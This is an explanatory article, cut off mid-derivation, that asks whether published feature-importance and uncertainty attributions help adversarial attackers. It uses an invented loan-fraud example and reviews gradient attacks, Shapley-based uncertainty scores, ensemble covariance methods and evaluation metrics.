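# How explanations of feature importance and model uncertainty can guide adversarial attacks

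## The concern and the ideas behind it

Feature attribution methods score each input of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to a prediction. Newer methods score each input by how much it contributed to the model's uncertainty, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) calls these methods the predominant approach to explaining uncertainty. People use both kinds of score to check models and to decide what data to collect next. An attacker might also want the scores to help decide which inputs to change when trying to fool a model.

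In an invented example, a lender's model predicts the probability of repayment from four entries on an application: income, existing debt, months in the current job and loan size. It also returns two bar charts, one showing how much each entry affected the prediction and the other how much each contributed to the model's uncertainty. For one rejected applicant, existing debt stands out in the first chart. Months in the current job stands out in the second, because few of the lender's past customers had only just changed employer. A credit analyst could use the charts to decide what to verify, checking the debt figure with a credit bureau and asking the employer for a letter. A fraudster preparing a false application could learn from the same charts to understate debt, and that a small lie about time in the job might change the prediction because the model has little data there.

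A chart of the features that drive a prediction can differ completely from a chart of the features that drive its uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example with two inputs, X and Z, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that follows a normal distribution with mean X and variance Z². A standard attribution method attributes the prediction entirely to X, although Z alone determines how widely the outcome varies around it. A fraudster who saw only the first chart would have no reason to change Z. Changing Z might not help the fraudster anyway, because in this example it leaves the predicted value unchanged.

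### Attacks and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed to make a model get it wrong. *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) dates the discovery of such examples to the end of 2013. It illustrates them with a photograph of a West Highland white terrier that a network labels "paper towel" with high confidence after a small perturbation. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong output, such as "paper towel", while other attacks try to produce any error.

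How much a ranking of inputs could help an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. A limited-knowledge attacker knows some facts, such as which features the model reads or their average values, but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Attackers without the parameters often build their attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images and found that perturbations tuned to attack one model's confidence scores did much less harm to three others.

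Attackers also work under a perturbation budget, which limits how many features they may change or by how much. Three measures are common. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the features that changed, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature. If the fraudster lowers the debt entry by 0.3 standardised units, raises the income entry by 0.4 and changes nothing else, the change measures 2 in $\ell_0$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 0.4 in $\ell_\infty$.

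How much a feature ranking helps an attacker depends largely on the norm used to limit the attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so the main choice left is the direction of each change. Under an $\ell_0$ limit of two, which makes the attack sparse, the attacker must pick two features out of perhaps hundreds, and picking them is most of the work. An $\ell_2$ limit falls in between, because the attack is more effective when more of the change goes to features that affect the output more strongly.

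The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a measure of the model's error, for parameters $\theta$, input $x$ and true label $y$. The attacker takes a single step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each feature moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula keeps the sign of each partial derivative and drops its size, so FGSM makes no use of which features matter most. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and clips the running result so that it never leaves the budget:

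$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_N, y)\big)\big\}$$

Tuna and colleagues report that it succeeds more often than FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, starts from a random point inside the budget and projects each step back into it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, projecting and clipping are the same operation, so PGD differs from an iterative attack that clips each step mainly in its random start. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses PGD as its standard example of a white-box attack.

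Attackers who want to change only a few pixels have long been able to rank the pixels themselves. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack uses the model's gradients to compute how strongly each pixel affects each class, changes the two most useful pixels, and repeats until the model misclassifies the image or the attack reaches its limit on changes.

A weak defence can look strong if it is tested only against weak attacks, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes defences supported only by experiments as often unreliable. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, became a standard test for this reason. It combines two forms of PGD that set their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack that needs only queries. An input counts as safe only if all four attacks fail. Some defences also need to be tested with an adaptive attack,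 which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input, seemed to work against a transferred attack but failed against one that took the smoothing into account.

### Scoring the inputs

For an input $x$ with $d$ features, a feature attribution method returns a score for each feature, $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_d(x)$. The method that takes the least compute is gradient times input, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the model's output $f$ with respect to that feature at $x$.

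Integrated gradients looks further than one point. It starts from a baseline $x'$, which *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes as an input absent of information (a black image, say), and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. Researchers call this property completeness.

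Shapley values come from game theory. The features are players, and a coalition $S$ of them earns the prediction one would expect from knowing their values alone, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. A feature's score is its weighted average contribution over all the coalitions that it could join:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

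Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, note that Shapley values account for the whole prediction, give identical features equal scores, and give a feature with no effect a score of zero. Calculating them exactly requires a sum over coalitions of features, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. In practice, people therefore use SHAP, a family of algorithms that approximate the sum or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) cautions that SHAP assumes independent features, which may be unrealistic, and that its scores do not imply causation.

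A simple example shows how the methods differ. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6. Gradient times input gives each feature a score of 6, for a total of 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 3, as do Shapley values if a missing feature counts as zero.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, so it remains even with more data. The lender's uncertainty about people who have just changed jobs is epistemic, since data on a few thousand more such customers would largely remove it. Whether a given borrower falls ill next year is, for the lender's purposes, aleatoric. Tuna and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a single sine curve. The aleatoric uncertainty is at one end, where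 the points scatter as they might from a faulty sensor, and the epistemic uncertainty is in the middle, where there are too few training points to determine the curve.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes more than one version of the model. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that start training from different random weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network: the user runs it many times, switching off random units on each run. Either way the average output serves as the prediction, and disagreement among the outputs as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, use ensembles and split the total with entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average output $\bar p$,

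$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose two networks give an applicant a 90% and a 10% chance of repaying. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the networks' disagreement. If both networks had predicted 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. Watson and colleagues use the same split but note that other researchers have challenged it.

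Tuna and colleagues chose dropout partly because the spread of its predictions has a gradient with respect to the input. An attacker can use that gradient to increase the spread, much as FGSM uses the gradient of the loss to increase the loss.

Uncertainty attribution is different from attribution uncertainty. Uncertainty attribution scores each feature by its contribution to the model's uncertainty, as in the lender's second chart. Attribution uncertainty is the uncertainty about a feature's score. In a breast-cancer example from Chau and colleagues, "worst perimeter" and "worst fractal dimension" contribute about equally to one prediction, but the score for "worst fractal dimension" is much less certain. A feature with a very uncertain score may turn out not to matter.

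### Published warnings

The danger in the loan example has at least one clear statement in print. Deng, Coker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees*, presented a way to measure how much a model relies on each variable and how sure one can be of the answer. The score of variable $j$ is its squared partial derivative, averaged over the $n$ training inputs:

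$$\psi_j(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x^j}(x_i)\right|^2$$

The method returns a probability distribution for $\psi_j$ instead of one number, so it measures attribution uncertainty. In a paragraph on societal impacts, Deng and colleagues write that bad actors could use it to probe the "input-variable uncertainty" of an existing system and "engineer more targeted white-box adversarial attacks". "Targeted" seems to mean aimed at chosen variables. They recommend that developers run the method themselves during formal verification and respond with data augmentation (extra, altered training examples) or randomised smoothing aimed at specific variables.

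The warning should be read as an informed guess by people who know the method well, because no experiment supports it. The main text tests the method on 240 simulated scenarios, 96 with synthetic inputs and 144 with inputs from census, heart-disease and heart-attack records, and measures how well it recovers the variables that truly drive the outcome. None of these tests involves attacking a model or trying either remedy.

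The guess was plausible, because a year earlier *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) had used the classifier's uncertainty to choose which regions of an image to perturb. But that attack computed the uncertainty itself rather than taking it from an explanation someone else had supplied.

Related papers mostly don't discuss misuse. Watson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Chau and colleagues present their methods as aids to honest users and don't mention misuse in their main texts. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) goes further, stating in its conference checklist, "There is no broader societal impact expected by our work done." This more optimistic view has some support, since importance scores can also expose an attack. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) studies classifiers that take a vote over random groups of features. To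 change the result, an attacker has to change the votes of groups that contain an altered feature, which tends to raise that feature's importance. The paper derives a lower bound on how many altered features must then appear among the top-ranked ones.

In the loan example, both charts work as intended, but some other attacks target the explanation or the uncertainty estimate itself. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats experiments, partly on German loan data, in which an adversary modifies a model that decides by race or gender so that explanation methods attribute its decisions to a harmless "foil" feature. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) imagines a system that uses uncertainty to judge whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis, and an attacker who inflates that uncertainty without knowing any correct answer.

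### Four claims to test

For an explanation to make an attack worse, four things have to be true together:

1. The explanation is accurate.
2. The features it marks are the ones worth changing.
3. The attacker could not get the same information more cheaply.
4. The attacker can see the explanation and can change those features.

The accuracy of explanations is most doubtful for inputs on which the model is most uncertain. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added columns of random noise to its datasets and measured what share of the SHAP scores went to the real columns. That share was consistently higher when epistemic uncertainty was low, and when it was high, the scores shifted substantially towards the noise. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) found that explanations often fail to reflect uncertainty in the data or the model's parameters.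 *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a very uncertain prediction may give users false confidence. These papers are concerned with honest users, but the same errors would also mislead a fraudster who relied on the explanations.

Even an accurate score measures what a feature contributed, whereas an attacker needs to know how much changing the feature would change the output. In the product example above, both features score 3 under integrated gradients, yet raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds only 0.2. Some methods are designed to measure the effect of changes. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) scores a variable by how much weaker an attack becomes when that variable has to stay fixed, so its top-ranked variables are worth changing almost by definition.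 Uncertainty scores are a much weaker guide to which variables are worth changing, as Watson's Z shows.

Whether attackers have easier sources of information than explanations matters most for the white-box attacker, the kind Deng and colleagues name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution methods as "deterministic functions" of the model and the input, and a white-box attacker has both. The attacker can also skip the explanation and compute a gradient in one backward pass, whereas Wang and colleagues report that methods that perturb the input often need thousands of forward passes for a single image. A partial exception is the spread that Deng's method puts around each $\psi_j$, which depends on the training data, so someone who stole only the weights could not reproduce it exactly.

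A black-box attacker has more to gain from explanations. Estimating a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time takes at least one extra query per feature. If the system publishes gradient times input, the attacker can divide each score by the feature's value to get the exact slope, wherever that value is not zero. The attacker then has some of the information that otherwise only a white-box attacker would have.

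An attacker also needs access to the explanation. Deng's score is an average over a whole dataset, so an attacker might find it in a published article without using the system, but it would be the same for every applicant. The attacker must then be able to change the marked features. Someone attacking an image file can alter any pixel, while a loan applicant can misstate an income but not a repayment history that the lender fetches from a credit bureau. And if the analyst asks for an employer's letter because of the second chart, the job entry may become the hardest entry on the form to falsify.

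## How importance and uncertainty are computed for each input

Uncertainty attribution, as in the lender's second chart, requires a number for the model's uncertainty about an applicant and a rule for dividing that number among the entries on the form. Most of these rules are familiar. According to *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021), popular attribution methods are easy to adapt by applying them to the entropy of the model's output instead of the output itself.

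To calculate attribution uncertainty, the lender computes one score from the first chart many times, for instance once for each network in an ensemble, and measures how much the results vary. Under certain conditions, the two calculations produce the same numbers.

### Dividing up the model's uncertainty

The most direct approach is to measure how fast the uncertainty changes as each feature changes. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this with a network that has a probability distribution over its weights $W$ instead of fixed weights. The network also receives a random input $z$, which stands for influences that nobody recorded. The variance of its prediction then has two parts:

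$$\sigma^2(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\sigma^2_W\big(\mathbb{E}_z[y \mid W, x]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\sigma^2_z(y \mid W, x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is the disagreement between different sets of weights once $z$ has averaged out. The aleatoric part is the variation that $z$ causes when the weights stay fixed. Depeweg and colleagues estimate both by drawing 200 sets of weights and 200 values of $z$ for each set, which takes 40,000 forward passes per input. They take the square root of each part, differentiate it with respect to each feature, and average the absolute slope over $N$ test inputs:

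$$I_i^{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{epistemic}}(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

The test data were 500 simulated points with $y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3|\cos(x_2/2)|\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and the points become sparser as $x_1$ grows. The method correctly attributed the epistemic uncertainty to $x_1$ and the aleatoric uncertainty to $x_2$.

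In records of a naval gas turbine, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor never change. The network learned to ignore both features when predicting, but both have high epistemic sensitivity because any other value would put the input in a region with no training data. An importance chart would place these features near the bottom, so the uncertainty scores add information that the chart lacks. For features with high epistemic sensitivity, Depeweg and colleagues advise careful monitoring or extra safety mechanisms to keep their values in regions where the model is confident. For features with high aleatoric sensitivity, they suggest looking for related, unmeasured variables.

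These sensitivities are averages of absolute values, so they give the same feature ranking for every input and don't show whether the uncertainty rises or falls. An attacker who has the model's parameters can find the ranking and direction for a particular input by computing the slope of the uncertainty at that input.

Shapley values give each input its own scores. Watson and colleagues keep the usual Shapley formula but change what a coalition $S$ of features earns. In their experiments it earns the entropy one would expect the model to have, knowing only the values of those features:

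$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

The scores add up to the entropy at this input minus the average entropy over all inputs. A positive score means the feature makes the model less certain than usual, and a negative score means it makes the model more certain.

In their example with two uniform inputs, $Y$ has mean $X$ and variance $Z^2$. The entropy is $\log z$ plus a constant, and $\log Z$ averages $-1$, so $X$ scores 0 and $Z$ scores $1 + \log z$ (in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). When $Z$ is 0.9, its score is 0.89, and when it is 0.1, the score is $-1.30$. When it is about 0.37, the score is 0, although $Z$ still determines all of the noise. A zero in this kind of chart can therefore mean either that an input is irrelevant or that its value is typical.

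The scores also depend on how the payoff is defined. Watson and colleagues analyse another game in which a coalition's payoff is $H(Y \mid x_S)$, the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows only the features in $S$. In that game $X$ would get a score as well, since knowing $X$ narrows down $Y$. Two lenders could therefore both use Shapley values of entropy but publish different charts for the same applicant because they chose different payoffs.

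Watson and colleagues tested the scores on simulated data in which five features determined the average outcome and five others determined the noise. With 2,000 training examples, the prediction scores and the noise scores each clustered around zero for the five features that had no effect on that quantity. In a harder version with 5,000 examples, they deleted half of the data at random, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.682, where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 40 features, computing each exact score requires evaluating more than 500 billion coalitions, although the smallest and largest, just over 0.1% of them, carry half of the total weight.

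Many models predict several things at once, such as a borrower's repayment in each of the next twelve months. Scoring the uncertainty of each month separately can miss a feature that affects only how the months move together. For example, if two outputs each have a fixed variance, raising the correlation between them from 0 to 0.92 leaves their individual entropies unchanged but lowers their joint entropy by 0.94 nats. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for three quantities: the entropy of each output alone, the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the joint entropy of all the outputs. A feature's scores for the second quantity add up to its joint score. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the feature's separate scores gives how much the feature contributes to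 the dependence between the outputs.

In a simulation with four outputs, one feature controlled only the correlation. It scored zero for every output alone, but it had the largest negative score once the calculation took earlier outputs into account. Koenen and colleagues also found that in a forecast of bike rentals, the temperature at 6 a.m. on one weekend day made the whole forecast more certain but made the rentals at different times of day much more dependent on each other.

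Shapley values are expensive for images, which have thousands of pixels. Wang and colleagues instead divide the uncertainty in a single backward pass, which has three steps:

1. They divide the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is already a sum over classes, so each class gets its own term. If $M$ networks give class $i$ the probabilities $p_{1,i}, \dots, p_{M,i}$, with average $\bar p_i$, its epistemic share is $-\bar p_i \log \bar p_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,i}\log p_{m,i}$. In the earlier example of two networks that put the chance of repayment at 90% and 10%, "repays" and "defaults" get about 0.27 bits each, which together make up the 0.53 bits of disagreement.
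2. They pass each class's share back to the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The proportions depend on how strongly each logit affects that class's probability. The method rescales them to add up to one, which also keeps them from becoming vanishingly small.
3. For each logit they use gradients to make a map of the pixels that affect it, rescale the map to add up to one, and multiply it by the logit's share. Adding the maps over all logits and averaging over the networks gives the final map.

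The pixel scores are constructed to be non-negative and to add up to the total uncertainty, so these properties are not evidence that the map highlights the right pixels. Without negative scores, the map also cannot show which pixels make the model more certain.

A blurring test by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They blurred the highest-scoring pixels, up to 2% or 5% of the image, and recorded the largest fall in epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over four image datasets and both limits, uncertainty fell by 61% with their method and by 54% with the plain gradient of the uncertainty. An attacker who can compute gradients can already use the plain gradient, so the finished map would add only a little, at least for this task. The task can also be hard. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, none of the methods reduced uncertainty by more than 32%.

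Another option is to train the model to predict its own noise. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a second output to a network, so that it returns a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ as well as a prediction $\hat\mu$. They train it first on squared error and then on this loss:

$$L = \sum_i \left[\log \hat\sigma_i^2 + \frac{(y_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

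Predicting a larger variance reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the log-variance term, so it lowers the loss only where errors are large. Any attribution method can then explain the variance output as if it were an ordinary prediction. The method covers only aleatoric uncertainty, but it needs no ensemble, and an existing network needs just one more column of weights in its last layer.

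Iversen and colleagues tested SHAP scores for the variance output on simulated data with 75 features, five of which controlled the noise. Averaged over 200 inputs, the scores put all five at the top. Scores for single inputs were less accurate. On average, 85% of the true noise features ranked in the top five when the noise was simple, and 70% when it was complex. The figures for Watson's Shapley method were 59% and 49%. CLUE, which looks for a similar input with less uncertainty and scores each feature by how much it changed, got 7%, no better than picking five features at random. A fraudster with one application sees the less accurate single-input scores.

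The results also depend on the choice of explainer. In an image version of the test, each picture contained a white digit that set the average outcome and a grey digit that set the noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a network, dividing each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed it. When applied to the variance output, LRP correctly assigned most of the relevance to the grey digit, while integrated gradients gave similar weight to both digits.

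### Disagreement across an ensemble

Two features can affect uncertainty jointly, but a chart with one bar per feature has no obvious way to show this. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) address this in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* by scoring pairs of features. They measure uncertainty as the variance $s^2$ of the predictions of $M$ networks. Variance is a combination of products of predictions, so if each prediction is a sum of feature contributions, multiplying two predictions gives one term for every pair of features.

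The calculation itself is short. The user explains each network separately with an ordinary attribution method, which gives feature $i$ a contribution $\phi_{m,i}$ in network $m$, and then computes the covariance of the contributions across the networks:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\phi_{m,i} - \bar\phi_i\big)\big(\phi_{m,j} - \bar\phi_j\big)$$

The diagonal entry $R_{ii}$ measures how much feature $i$'s contribution varies across the networks. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the variations in two features' contributions reinforce each other and negative if they cancel. When each network's contributions add up to its prediction, all the entries of $R$ add up to $s^2$.

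Here is an example with three networks and two features:

| Network | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The variance of feature 1's contribution is 2/3, and that of feature 2's is 1/6. Their covariance is $-1/3$ and counts twice because it appears on both sides of the diagonal. The prediction's variance is therefore 2/3 + 1/6 − 2/3 = 1/6. It is this small because a network that gives more weight to feature 1 gives less to feature 2, so the disagreements largely cancel. If a chart showed only the two features' variances, they would add up to 5/6, five times the prediction's variance.

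Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the matrix to one score per feature. One keeps only the diagonal, which gives 0.67 for feature 1 and 0.17 for feature 2. The other adds up each row, which gives 0.33 and $-0.17$. Feature 2 is a source of uncertainty by its diagonal score but appears to reduce it by its row sum.

The two scores are answers to different questions. Suppose each network is linear with no constant term, so that raising a feature by a fraction $t$ raises its contribution by the same fraction. If $r_i$ is the row sum for feature $i$, a little algebra gives the new variance:

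$$s^2 + 2t\,r_i + t^2 R_{ii}$$

The row sum matters most for small changes and the diagonal for large ones. Doubling feature 1 raises the variance from 0.17 to 1.5. Doubling feature 2 makes all three networks predict 5, so the variance falls to zero. Someone who used the diagonal scores to choose which features to increase to raise the model's uncertainty would be wrong about feature 2. In this linear case, the row sum is exactly half the gradient-times-input score for the variance, so a white-box attacker can get it without computing the matrix.

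In their own test, Bley and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features one at a time and tracked how quickly the variance fell. They used ensembles of ten networks on seven tabular datasets and the 100 most uncertain test inputs in each. They measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. Diagonal scores from LRP averaged 0.269, row sums from LRP 0.284, gradient times input on the variance 0.338, and plain slopes, the kind Depeweg and colleagues use, 0.482. The order was similar with Monte Carlo dropout. However, removing a feature is a large change, which favours diagonal scores over slopes, so the test gives little evidence about which score is the better guide to small changes.

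Two applications suggest that the matrix can find real causes of uncertainty. Bley and colleagues trained ensembles to classify celebrity portraits as male or female, leaving every picture with a hat or every picture with glasses out of the training data. For test images with the missing item, the uncertainty scores concentrated on that item. In a forecast of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, the off-diagonal entries showed a strong interaction around midnight between high renewable output and low demand. A chart of separate features would have left out this interaction. Iversen and colleagues point out that the method works only for ensembles and cannot explain aleatoric uncertainty.

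### Uncertainty about the scores themselves

The diagonal entry $R_{ii}$ is the variance of feature $i$'s score across the ensemble, so it also measures attribution uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* gives two conditions for treating it as both. The explainer must be linear in the prediction, so that explaining a weighted sum of predictions gives the same weighted sum of explanations. Its scores must also add up to the prediction. According to the paper, LRP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but explainers that rely on random sampling do not.

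An explainer that uses random sampling adds uncertainty that doesn't come from the model. For example, the predictions of three identical networks have no variance, but the explainer would still give each network slightly different scores, and the diagonal would show those differences as uncertainty.

Even without sampling, the variance matches the sum of the whole matrix, not the sum of its diagonal. With integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, so the matrix adds up to the variance of that difference. This equals the variance of the prediction if all the networks agree at the baseline.

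Gaussian processes allow an exact version of the calculation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and after training its values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. Chau and colleagues use this to compute what they call stochastic Shapley values. The payoff of a coalition is an average of the function over the unknown features, and an average of jointly normal values is itself normal. Each Shapley value is in turn a fixed weighted sum of payoffs. If the payoffs have mean $m$ and covariance $V$, and the matrix $A$ holds the Shapley weights, the scores follow this distribution:

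$$\phi \sim \mathcal{N}\big(Am,\; A V A^\top\big)$$

The user gets an error bar for every score, and the covariances show which scores would rise and fall together. The Shapley values add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction, so the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the model's uncertainty about that gap. The ensemble matrix has the same structure but uses a few trained networks in place of the exact distribution.

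LIME is the usual tool for models that only return predictions. It generates random variations of the input, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the variations closest to the input. The coefficients are the importance scores, and they change with each new set of random variations. BayesLIME fits a Bayesian regression instead and returns an interval around each score. The interval reflects how well the sampled variations determine the explanation, so it can be very narrow even when the model being explained has almost no relevant data.

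Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, use the model's decision boundary to make LIME more stable. They find the boundary point nearest to the input, compute the attributions there, and vary the high-scoring features over a wider range when generating variations of the input. On a set of diabetes records, the spread of the top feature's score fell from 0.011 to 0.0092, but the figure for the top two features rose from 0.0117 to 0.013. An attacker who could find the nearest boundary point would have little need for the explanation, because a step just past that point is the smallest successful adversarial change in the $\ell_2$ norm.

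### How far the scores can be trusted

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* evaluated uncertainty attributions with eight metrics. It used the diagonal of Bley's matrix, computed with Monte Carlo dropout or with a variant that switches off connections instead of units. One dataset described wines by 11 chemical measurements and the other was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. There were five explainers for the wines and four for the digits, and 100 test inputs in each of five rounds of training. These are the wine results for four of the explainers, with Monte Carlo dropout:

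| Metric | What it measures | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Uncertainty left as top features go | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | Similarity of scores between reruns | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability (rank) | Similarity of rankings between reruns | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
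| Relative input stability | Change in scores after small input changes | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity | How evenly the scores spread over features | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Relative rank improvement | Rise in rank of a feature made abnormal | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity (cosine) | Match with a theoretical approximation | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
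| Conveyance similarity (rank) | Same, for rankings | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

SHAP does well on some rows and very poorly on others, and its complexity score may explain why. With 11 features, the highest possible complexity is about 2.40, for a completely flat chart, and SHAP scores 2.378. Two nearly flat charts have high cosine similarity because they are alike overall, but the order of their bars is mostly noise, so rerunning the explanation produces an essentially new ranking. Anyone who looked only at cosine similarity or input stability would conclude that SHAP was one of the better choices.

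For most of the metrics, the correlation between explainers was also below 0.5, so an input with a good score under one explainer often had a poor score under another. For feature flipping, this correlation was 0.82 on the wines but 0.04 on the digits. One reason may be that replacing a feature can produce an unnatural input, which creates new uncertainty while removing the old. Relative rank improvement and conveyance similarity are both supposed to measure whether uncertainty reaches the right features, but the correlation between them was close to zero. The paper interprets this as a sign that they provide complementary information. It also means that a good result on one of them is weak evidence that a chart is right.

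The experimenters inverted the colours of random patches in the digit images and expected the altered pixels to rise in the uncertainty ranking. Instead, those pixels fell with every explainer. The paper leaves open whether the attributions or the metric are at fault, but either is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect tampering with an uncertainty map.

In the wine results, the methods that did best overall were LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, all of which need access to the model's internals. LIME and sampled SHAP need only queries, but their rankings were close to random. A black-box attacker who tried to build the chart from queries might therefore learn very little, so a system that published reliable scores would give that attacker information that is otherwise hard to get.

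This applies to the covariance method but not to every use of SHAP. In the experiments of Iversen and colleagues, a version of SHAP that needs only queries was the most accurate explainer on most of the tabular data. It explained a single variance output, so its sampling errors could not be mistaken for disagreement between networks. A black-box attacker could use SHAP in the same way on any system that reports a variance with each prediction.

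Larger importance scores are not necessarily more stable. Madaan and colleagues ran explainers 100 times on each of 100 inputs with the same settings. The correlation between a feature's score and its spread across runs averaged 0.128 on the diabetes records and 0.0104 on simulated data with 100 features. They had hoped for a negative correlation, which would have meant that the most important features had the most certain scores. The spread measures only the explainer's randomness, so the result does not show whether the model is more or less certain about important features. The instability also varied a lot between inputs. With LIME, about 69% of the diabetes cases had almost the same explanation on every run, compared with about 28% of the simulated ones.

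*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also found that SHAP scores drift towards noise features when the model's own epistemic uncertainty is high. So if the uncertainty chart shows a tall bar for months in the job for the applicant who has just changed jobs, that is also a reason to doubt the bar for existing debt on the importance chart.

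## What theory predicts about attacking uncertain features

Even if both of the lender's charts are accurate, the entries with the tallest bars may be the wrong ones for the fraudster to falsify. For small changes, a short calculation shows which entries are best to falsify and when a ranking of features is useful.

### The best small change

The decision margin $m(x)$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the runner-up. The prediction is right as long as the margin is positive, so an attacker tries to push it below zero. If $g_i$ is the slope of the margin with respect to feature $i$, a small change $\delta$ gives approximately

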